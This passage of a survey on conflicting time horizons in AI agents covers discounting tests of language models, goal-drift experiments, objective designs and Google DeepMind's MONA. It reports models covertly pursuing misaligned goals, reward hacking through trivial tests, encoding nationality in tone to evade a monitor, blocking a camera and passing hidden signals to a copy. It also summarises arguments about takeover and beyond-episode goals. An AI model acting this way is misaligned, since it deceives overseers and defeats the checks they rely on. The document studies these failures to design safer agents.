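Different horizons can also make agents with the same goal appear to have different goals. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to recover a shared reward function from the behaviour of several experts whose discount factors are unknown. They mention doctors deciding how quickly to take patients off a ventilator, where a more aggressive approach suggests a shorter horizon.

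An observer who guesses the discount factors wrong can rule out the true reward. Suppose one farm robot harvests and another invests, and an observer wants to work out how much more the irrigated field yields per step. It actually yields twice as much, and the robots' discount factors are 0.5 and 0.95. An observer who knows those two factors can conclude that the irrigated field yields between 1.17 and 8 times as much. One who assumes 0.9 and 0.99 will conclude that it yields between 1.03 and 1.37 times as much, which excludes the true answer.

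Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms that search for the reward and the discount factors together. The first is for experts who always choose the best action, and the second is for experts who sometimes choose worse ones in a predictable way. They tested both on three small simulated tasks with three experts each. The algorithms recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not their exact values. The inferred rewards usually carried over well to similar tasks, although the second algorithm got part of the reward wrong in the simplest task.

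More experts make the problem easier, because each one adds more constraints than unknowns. In a search at intervals of 0.01 with three experts of the second kind, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour. Yao and colleagues also tested two experts in the simplest task, and found a reward that fitted the behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of those rewards led to poor behaviour in new tasks.

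The experts had different horizons, and the first algorithm requires every pair of them to choose differently in at least one state. These disagreements didn't have to be resolved, because each expert followed its own policy. The improvement was in what an observer could infer, and no expert's learning or objective changed. An observer of a single agent that combines several horizons has less information, because there is only one policy to observe.

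### Why one score can't stand for several goals

All the learning agents in these experiments had a single reward. Even the investor's two purchases earned the same kind of points under the same discount curve. An Atari agent's ten outputs all predict the same score, but over different horizons. If they lead to different choices, the experimenter can use the final score to see which horizon gave the better one.

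In a game, the discount factor is often just a setting that helps the agent earn more points. The delivery robot has no such score. If deliveries have a discount factor of 0.9 and recharging has one of 0.99, a higher total across the two goals may only mean that the robot has neglected its parcels. Changing the discount factors to raise that total would also change how much a delay matters for each goal.

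*Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (2022) comes closer to the problem of distinct goals. It proposes learning several rewards in a single set of Q-values, each with its own time scale, and notes that the hyperbolic method handles only one reward. In an earlier approach by Edwards and colleagues, the agent learned separate values for each subtask, and a person then had to choose between the resulting policies.

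An experimenter could test subgoal conflict directly by training separate outputs for deliveries and recharging, and recording which action each output favours at every step. The experimenter could then change one discount factor while keeping the rewards and training the same, and report the results for each goal separately. This would show how often the goals conflict and which one does worse when they do.

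## Tests of language-model agents with short and long goals

A language-model agent has no discount factor that an experimenter can change. It gets some of its goals from written instructions and others from training, and neither source fixes how much a delay matters. For example, a trading agent's instructions to grow a fund to $5 billion and then cut its emissions include an order and a condition for moving on, but no discount factor. Developers can use a discount factor in training, as Ayoub and colleagues did, but theirs depended on the length of the model's reasoning and doesn't determine how the trained model will weigh this quarter's profits against next year's emissions.

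The theorems about discounting therefore apply only loosely to these agents. A model that departs from its plan may just have misread its instructions or lost track of its progress, so we can't infer a pair of discount factors from the departure.

### Choices between money now and money later

Researchers can try to measure how a model weighs the future by offering it the kinds of choices that economists offer people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. Across several models, hyperbolic curves fitted the choices better as model size increased, while exponential curves fitted them worse.

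The longest delays best distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year. With exponential discounting, the equivalent sum grows by half every year and reaches about $7,600 after five years. With hyperbolic discounting, it reaches only $3,500.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question test designed for people. The test estimates k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve (κ in the earlier section). People had a k of about 0.013 per day, so a reward lost half its value for them in about 77 days. The models, including ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had values below 0.005, which means the same loss took more than 200 days. Reasoning step by step before answering made the 4-billion-parameter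 model more present-biased and the 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Studies disagree about whether such numbers describe a stable preference. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Most of the recent ones answered consistently, and 36 variations of the prompt made little difference to how patient they appeared. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much less consistency. A consistent chooser should take the later sum more often when it is larger and less often when the wait is longer, but most of the models tested, including some that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, because *Sparks of Rationality* included small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and *EconEvals* found that newer models were generally more consistent.

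A model's patience also depends on the priorities set in its prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under present-oriented and future-oriented prompts. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards under future-oriented prompts, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

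These questionnaires ask for one-off choices, which can't show whether a model would break a plan. Millner and Heal found the same weakness in the experiment with human planners. A model could also produce a hyperbolic curve by imitating the people who wrote its training text.

### Deadlines in the prompt

An experimenter can set a horizon by stating a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt also set a deadline of between one and five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time.

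Between 47% and 53% of the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the payment that would arrive too late. The order of the two options affected its choice, but the size of the payment had almost no effect. For example, a model that always picks the first option will be wrong half the time if the experimenter presents both orders equally often. So this failure is weak evidence of how much the model values the future.

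Only some of the strongest of the 30 models tested chose correctly at least 95% of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the horizon without changing the prompt. They added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 while it processed text. At the best setting, this more than tripled the odds that the model would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one. Stronger steering degraded its writing. The same part of the network also carries information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so it isn't specific to patience. Still, this method comes closer than any questionnaire to raising γ without changing anything else.

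### Waiting for a larger reward

Two test designs have a model make the same choice repeatedly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a better one. At each step, the model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) runs a similar test minute by minute with several agents.

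Discounting can't explain why a model that knows how long it has to wait would start waiting and then give up. Suppose it weights a reward t minutes away by 1/(1+0.1t) and can take one treat at any time or wait eight minutes for two. The two treats are worth 1.11 at the start, so it waits. Four minutes later they are worth 1.43, while the single treat is still worth 1. The advantage of waiting grows every minute, as it would with any discount curve that falls with delay.

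In the dollar example, both rewards got closer as time passed. Here the small reward is always available immediately, so only the large one gets closer. A child might still give up for fear that the experimenter won't come back, but *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* removes uncertainty about whether the reward will arrive. If a model gives up anyway, the cause is more likely to be randomness or something in the conversation. Both designs vary the persona the model is told to adopt and its exposure to other agents, which could help identify such causes.

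### Returning to the main goal

Agents may also fail to return to a long-term goal after working on something else for a while. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this kind of departure from an assigned goal "goal drift". They tested for it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund, with each step representing a quarter.

In the condition closest to a conflict between horizons, the agent's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. As a step towards that goal, it was instructed to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to look up the fund's size, notice that it had passed the threshold, and then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. An agent could satisfy both goals by following the instructions in order, so one that kept maximising profit past the threshold would be treating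 a means to its main goal as an end in itself.

Arike and colleagues measured drift over the ten steps after the threshold, in two ways:

drift through action = b − e

drift through inaction = h − h₀

Here b is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its main goal in an undisturbed run, and e is the same share in the test. If b is 80% and e is 60%, the drift is 0.2. For inaction, h is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks from the profit phase that the agent should have sold, and h₀ is the same share in the undisturbed run. Negative scores count as zero.

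In a separate condition, the agent had one goal for 30 steps while emails and news stories nudged it towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. The middle column below shows the drift through action when the goal was profit and the instructions only stated that goal.

| Model | Drift under pressure with a brief prompt | Behaviour after a temporary profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through action, and very little through inaction |
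| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no drift through action without added pressure, but growing drift through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after a profit phase of only 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model when given a temporary goal, though it was among the worst in the other condition. It never drifted through action in those 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, usually more through inaction than through action. The instructions explicitly told them to sell the high-emission stocks, so unclear instructions don't explain their failure to sell.

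### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, so that the agent minimised emissions first and then had to maximise profit. They also changed the score to one that depends only on what the agent holds at the time:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

If an agent has 70% of its budget in stocks that fit its goal and 30% in stocks that don't, it scores 0.3. This score returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio, whereas the 2025 score for action keeps early mistakes in the average.

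Under pressure alone, every newer model kept to its goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. Switching goals was harder. Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over a portfolio and conversation history from GPT-4o mini, which had failed to switch goals properly. The last two columns show whether each model consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over.

| Model | Drift after its own first phase of 32 steps | Recovers after GPT-4o mini's 16-step phase | Recovers after GPT-4o mini's 32-step phase |
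|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Low | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Low | No | No |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, both versions | Higher | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Higher | No | No |

Most of the models that failed to recover put new money into profitable stocks, in line with their goal, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Each condition had ten runs, and results differed widely between runs, so the table is better evidence that inherited drift happens than that the models rank in this exact order. All of these models were at least a year old by December 2026.

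In a second environment, the models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their instructions were to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to go by medical need instead. They recovered better than in the first environment, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after inheriting a botched switch from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Each condition had only five runs.

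### Forgetting, ambiguity and imitation

In both experiments, the agent tended to stick with whatever it had been doing first, so goal drift is hard to explain by a preference for nearer rewards. Such a preference could lead an agent to pursue quick profits at the expense of a distant environmental goal, but the models in the 2026 experiment held on to environmental stocks when they should have been making money.

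Growing distance from the original instructions can't be the main cause of the agent's drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, drift fell substantially on almost every measure. Other agents could still forget their goals. Chen and colleagues distinguish how much text a model can attend to at once from whether information survives between steps or sessions. The second depends on the surrounding software, which may summarise or delete earlier text, so an agent could lose its long-term goal even in a short conversation.

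Unclear instructions explain more of the drift. When Arike and colleagues added a reminder that the agent had only one goal and should completely ignore the other, drift under pressure fell significantly for every model. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini followed its goal only imperfectly after a takeover until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with the same clarification. A message from a worried investor may also make it unclear whether the model's employer still wants profit above everything else, particularly if the original instructions were brief.

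Whose instructions a model follows does not fully explain its drift either. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt, which sets an agent's standing instructions, and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often but was among the models most prone to drift, while the Gemini models usually followed the user and drifted less.

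Arike and colleagues favour imitation as the main explanation for the drift. A language model continues the text it is given, and after 32 quarters of buying profitable stocks, the obvious continuation is to buy more. To test this, they replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, and the models drifted more as the number of strings grew. The models that did worst in this test were mostly the ones that had drifted most in the original test, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant. The test is also rather indirect, since a model that copies random strings will fail at any goal.

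The takeover experiments are stronger evidence, because the newer models mostly behaved well until they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues found a similar hint when they rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Reasoning before acting may help a model break a pattern, though it didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 much when the model had to switch goals by itself.

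Preferences from training probably matter too. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while building software and found that they drifted more readily in one direction than the other. It names the agent's existing values, pressure from its surroundings and accumulated context as likely factors.

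### Running a company for 500 days or 50

A much longer test from 2026 put 16 language models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and had to finish with as much cash as possible. It wrote Python code to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Costs often came weeks before the income they produced, and competitors and customers changed over time.

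| Manager | Final cash in the best of three runs | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

No other model finished with more than $0.1 million. The fixed-rule program had an advantage because its designers searched through many versions and kept the best. But even its result was far below the $2.2 billion they roughly estimated was possible.

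The designers then shortened the period to 50 days, a tenth of its original length, and told the models to maximise their cash by the end. None of the models they evaluated finished above its starting balance. The models should have done better over the shorter period if long horizons had been their only difficulty, so the result suggests that they had trouble predicting and coordinating their decisions even over several weeks. In the full test, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run.

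But the shorter test differs from the longer one in more than difficulty, because a manager with 50 days has less time to earn back what it spends on growth. The right strategy may be to invest very little. To know how badly the models did, we would need to compare their results with the best possible result over 50 days.

Neither version isolates a conflict between horizons, because the company has only one goal, final cash, and one deadline. The manager must choose between spending and saving, but a good enough forecast would settle that choice. A model may spend too much because it overestimates future sales, or too little because it overlooks an opportunity. We can't tell from the final balance whether the model also gave the distant future too little weight.

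The software around the model made a large difference too. In the main test, it cleared the model's history every simulated week and kept only the instructions and a file of notes. When the designers ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programs made for software engineering, both models took far fewer turns per day and did worse. Chen and colleagues say that this kind of software, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

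An agent may stop exploring early because it has a short horizon or because it is overconfident in its first good plan. In one of Fish and colleagues' tasks, an agent had 100 periods to find the best way to spend a purchasing budget, and its instructions stressed the need to explore. On the harder versions, o3-mini tried fewer different plans than o4-mini, which tried fewer than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Exploring more wasn't clearly linked to a higher score.

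### Separating a conflict from a lack of skill

One experiment, in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), does give agents an immediate task and a long-term goal that conflicts with it. Models including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much more likely to pursue a misaligned goal covertly when their instructions included such a long-term goal. *SchemeArena* reports no separate result for a long-term goal that is compatible with the task, so the increase might come from the conflict, or just from giving the model a second goal whose content invites misbehaviour.

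When Fish and colleagues test how a model trades off two objectives, they also give it the same or a similar task with only one objective, to check whether it has the necessary skill. If it can't do the single-objective task, its behaviour with both objectives is weak evidence of its priorities.

The same check would work for the robot with a parcel and a battery. A researcher could describe the robot's situation to a language model and ask it to meet each deadline alone, then both together. If the model met each deadline alone but missed one when given both, the researcher could move only the recharging deadline and see whether the model's first step changed. The researcher could also start every trial with an empty history, so that the model couldn't imitate earlier behaviour, and ask it to restate both deadlines to catch misunderstandings.

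Even then, a wrong first step could come from poor scheduling. To attribute the mistake to the time horizon, the researcher would also have to show that the model could work out the correct order when asked directly but chose the wrong one when acting. No study of deployed systems has isolated a conflict between time horizons in this way, and all the agents described here worked in simulations or answered hypothetical questions.

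## Designing an objective with several horizons

An agent's designer can deal with many conflicts between time horizons before the agent acts, by choosing how its objective treats time. The main options remove different conflicts, and the support for them ranges from proofs to informal arguments.

| Design | Conflict it removes | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor for all goals | Broken plans | Misstates how patient some goals are | Proof |
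| Weights that depend on history | Broken plans | The first moment's preferences rule for ever | Proof, with worked examples for two compromises |
| Deadlines and constraints | Patient goals crowding out urgent ones | No guidance once a deadline has passed | Worked examples and argument |
| Separate rewards for choosing and carrying out subtasks | Subtasks done in the wrong order or the wrong way | The designer has to foresee each conflict | Proof and simulations |
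| A one-step horizon with an overseer's approval | Harmful long-term strategies | The agent learns only what the overseer can foresee | Proof, small experiments and a disputed argument |

### One discount factor for every goal

If the designer gives every goal the same discount factor, Pitis's impossibility theorem does not apply, so the agent can add up the goals' rewards and still keep to its plans. But the shared factor misstates how much a delay matters for at least one goal.

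Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which we can calculate this cost. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they renovate it, each loses $1 million, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

| Plan | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate now | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
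| Renovate after one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| Renovate after two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Renovate after three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never renovate | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

An agent that used one discount factor for both owners would renovate at once if the factor were above 4/7, or about 0.57, and would never renovate if it were below. No shared factor would make it wait for exactly two years. The better of its two options is worth 13.5 by the owners' discount factors, about 4% less than the best plan. An agent that kept both factors but made a new plan every year would do no better, because each year it would plan to wait two more years and so would never renovate.

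Keeping both discount factors while requiring a simple stationary policy can make the computation harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two owners who receive identical rewards. This means that no known method is fast on every large problem. There is a fast method for finding the best plan whose actions can depend on the step number, as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together.

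Pitis asks whether all goals ought to share one correct discount rate, but leaves the question open. If such a rate exists, using it for every goal would be correct as well as convenient.

### Weights that depend on history

Pitis's own proposal keeps each goal's discount factor and changes the goal's weight instead. After every step, the agent makes this update:

new weight of goal i = old weight of goal i × γᵢ/γ_Σ

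Here γᵢ is the goal's own discount factor and γ_Σ is the one the agent applies to the combined reward. The relative weights are the same as in Millner and Heal's formula. Pitis's version also covers discount factors that depend on what the agent does, in which case counting steps isn't enough. Even then, the agent only has to store one extra number for each goal, rather than its whole history.

Pitis proves that this update makes the combined preferences time consistent, but the proof doesn't determine γ_Σ. For the agent that works or plays, the next table shows the weighted rewards for two choices of γ_Σ:

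| Day | Play, γ_Σ = 0.9 | Work, γ_Σ = 0.9 | Play, γ_Σ = 0.5 | Work, γ_Σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The reward for play shrinks when γ_Σ = 0.9, and the reward for work grows when γ_Σ = 0.5. The agent plays once and then works in both cases, because changing γ_Σ multiplies both of a day's rewards by the same number. Pitis suggests using the highest individual discount factor, or choosing γ_Σ so that the weights always sum to 1, but warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work. The choice is partly ethical, because it sets the scale for comparing preferences at different moments.

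To stay consistent, the agent must always follow the preferences it had at the first moment. Giving every later self a positive weight in the objective is hardly better than letting the first self decide alone. If the weights add up to a finite total, some finite group of early selves holds almost all of it, and their preferences determine what the agent does.

The designer could instead choose the stationary policy with the highest value averaged over all the situations it leads to. In the example, that policy is to work every day, which has a value of 3.00. But a single day of play at the start would raise the first self's total to 3.20 without lowering any later self's total. Economists have shown that no rule can both treat all generations equally and accept every change that helps someone and harms no one.

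### Letting later preferences back in

Pitis proposes two compromises that give up a little consistency. In N-step commitment, the agent updates its weights for N steps, resets them to their original values and starts again. The agent choosing between work and play would then play once every N days. Judged from day 0, this schedule is worth 3.04 if N is 10 and 3.19 if N is 30, so the day-0 agent loses very little.

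The delivery robot that began to neglect its parcels in the sixth round would deliver every parcel on time if it also reset its weights at the start of every six-step round. But a reset can break a plan that runs past it. And if N is 1, the agent that works or plays goes back to playing forever.

The other compromise, historical discounting, replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ_Σ) + (1−η) × weight by current preferences

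The number η (eta) ranges from 0, where the agent starts afresh at every step, to 1, where it is fully consistent. In the original example with γ_Σ = 0.9, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it plays for more than one day before starting work, and at 0.6 or below it plays forever.

The choice of γ_Σ now affects what the agent does. With η = 0.85, it plays for two days if γ_Σ is 0.9 but for only one day if γ_Σ is 0.5. In the second case the weight on work grows without limit, so the current preferences soon have almost no influence, which defeats the purpose of the compromise.

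Pitis also considers a version where the agent's tastes change. Over the first ten days, it goes from liking daily play to liking occasional play, which earns 0.5 points only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days. This new goal has a discount factor of 0.9.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then one day in ten | 2.635 |
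| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then one day in ten | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays one day in ten | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

These values can't show which η is best, because they measure only what the agent wanted on the first day, and η = 1 is necessarily best by that measure. By the later tastes, playing one day in ten is worth 3.31, counting from a day of play, while always working is worth 3.00. With η = 0.9, the first self gives up about 0.1 points and the later selves get the occasional play they want. That seems a good trade-off here, but Pitis supports the two compromises with examples and informal reasoning and offers no theorem about how much any self can lose.

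### Turning urgent goals into deadlines

A designer can take an urgent goal out of the sum and state it as a condition. The delivery robot's objective could be to deliver each parcel within four steps of its arrival and to recharge as early as that condition allows. Because the deadline applies to each parcel separately, no reward for recharging would justify a late delivery in any round. The minimum total in the earlier section on constrained problems didn't provide this protection, because the agent could meet it in the first two days.

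The designer has to allow for bad luck. With a 1% risk of breakdown per step, the robot has a 96.1% chance of delivering a parcel on time even if it sets off at once. It can meet a rule that requires a 95% chance, but no plan can meet one that requires 97%. If two parcels for opposite ends of town arrive together, the robot may be unable to meet both deadlines, so it needs a further rule for choosing between them.

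A deadline also leaves out how much a delay matters. Once a parcel is certain to be late, the robot has no reason to deliver it. A discounted reward would still favour delivering it sooner, so the designer may need to combine a deadline with a discounted reward.

Deadlines may also make a model safer. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares a model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space with one that wants to make between three and five before 5 pm today. The second model can get more than 99% of what it wants without seizing power, and a takeover that took six months to prepare would come too late to help it. This argument depends on the five-paperclip limit as well as the deadline. Even a model that only has to solve a maths problem could use huge amounts of computing power repeatedly checking its answer.

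The deadline also has to limit which outcomes count toward the model's objective, not just when the model does the work. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose objective is for a number in a database never to change. The model may earn that number in five minutes, but it then has a reason to guard the database indefinitely. A delivery robot whose objective includes its permanent punctuality record would have the same reason to guard that record.

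A condition is a simple case of a preference that isn't a weighted sum, since delivering one parcel early doesn't make up for delivering another late. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main methods for such preferences each handle effects on a particular timescale, but that none handles several in one problem. For example, a passenger might refuse any ride that is too rough and also care about the average fare over a year. The paper supports its argument with a numerical example, which is better evidence that the gap exists than of how often designers will run into it.

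### Separate rewards for choosing and doing

A designer can write two rewards for an agent that divides its task into subtasks, one for choosing subtasks and one for carrying them out. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea. The reward for choosing a subtask can depend on the state and the previous subtask, while the reward for carrying it out can depend on the state, the action and the current subtask.

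They prove that this scheme can express some instructions that a single reward depending only on the state and the action can't. In one of their simulated kitchens, the agent has to move apples and eggs to the sink, and each delivery should differ from the last. Whether it should pick up an apple depends on what it delivered last, and the state doesn't record that. The designer could also solve this by adding the last delivery to the state. As with Pitis's weights, the scheme can express more because it lets the reward depend on history.

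In the experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote the rewards as computer code from a description of the task and the instructions. Qian and colleagues generated 24 candidates for each setting, threw out the code that didn't run, and trained agents on the rest. The table counts only the candidates whose agents completed the task, and shows how many of these agents followed the instruction about subtasks as well as possible:

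| Simulated task | Instruction | Separate rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another | 77% | 13% |
| Moving apples and eggs | Deliver a different item each time | 88% | 0% |
| Making a salad | Chop the ingredients in a set order | 93% | 10% |

The salad result is the most informative, because a single reward can express that instruction. GPT-4o wrote a correct single reward only once, because it had to work out from coordinates what the agent was chopping. Separate rewards are therefore easier to write as well as more expressive. People who watched videos of the salad agents rated how well the agents followed the instruction at 4.5 out of 5 with separate rewards and 1.7 with a single reward. However, only 15 people took part in each of the two tasks tested this way.

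None of these instructions involved a conflict between time horizons. In the mathematical model, both levels use the same discount factor, and the reward for a subtask still stops when the subtask ends. A robot that drains its battery by driving to the customer at full speed would keep doing so unless the designer wrote a rule against it. The exit values described earlier can correct such a mistake even if nobody has identified its cause, but only if the agent can estimate them accurately.

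### A short horizon with far-sighted approval

A designer can also avoid conflicts inside the agent by giving it a single, very short horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose training an agent to maximise only the score of its present action:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

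With a discount factor of 0, the farm robot would always harvest, which earns 1 point per step. But if an overseer who expects the channel to be worth digging adds 2 points of approval for each step of digging, the robot digs even though it ignores future rewards, because the overseer has already taken them into account.

Rewarding a useful step backfired in Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment only when the agent was patient. MONA trains agents to be as impatient as possible.

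MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all of these. The proof doesn't rule out an agent misleading the overseer about the present step, so MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

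MONA moves the conflict from the agent to the overseer, who still has to weigh the goals against each other and needs consistent weights just as much as the agent did. If the overseer of the agent that works or plays adds up the two discounted totals afresh each morning, the overseer will approve of play every day, just as the agent chose it every day when it planned for itself.

### What the MONA experiments found

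Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that almost any code would pass. On average over ten runs of each method, its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

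In the second task, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the experimenters swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap made no difference.

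The third task was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

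Farquhar and colleagues also varied the agent's horizon in the grid. As the horizon grew, the agent first learned the task and then learned to cheat. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to succeed, but even with very noisy approval, at some horizon it did the task without cheating. A designer can therefore choose a horizon between one step and the whole task.

MONA's benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the approval. The model soon learned to pass hidden information to the frozen copy. The approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance, because basing it on how the plan turned out would make MONA ordinary training again.

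Good approval is hard to automate. Heath trained simple classifiers to supply it on the grid. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. Because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

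MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the program AlphaGo that baffled the best human Go players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because better monitoring was enough to catch most cheating. They presented MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

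### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

Training a model over a short horizon may not prevent it from learning goals with a longer one. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that training rewards as a unit. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, defines it more strictly as the period beyond which an action's consequences have no direct effect on training. A model could still learn goals that concern what happens after that period. Similarly, some people care about the next trillion years, although evolution has had only a few billion years to shape them.

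Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* describes a model that learns to collect gold coins. If it never has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, a goal of getting coins in this episode and a goal of getting coins over all time earn the same reward. The unlimited goal may even be easier to learn because it has no deadline to specify, a point *Non-myopia stories* makes with a model that collects stamps.

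Far-sighted approval could make such goals more likely. Carlsmith considers training a model in short episodes and rewarding it for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits years later, which is very close to what MONA does. This training gives the model practice thinking about the distant future. Evaluators could also misjudge what the model wants, because they may not be able to tell from the plan alone whether it wants honest profits or would accept serious harm to others along the way. Carlsmith concludes that training for long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or short.

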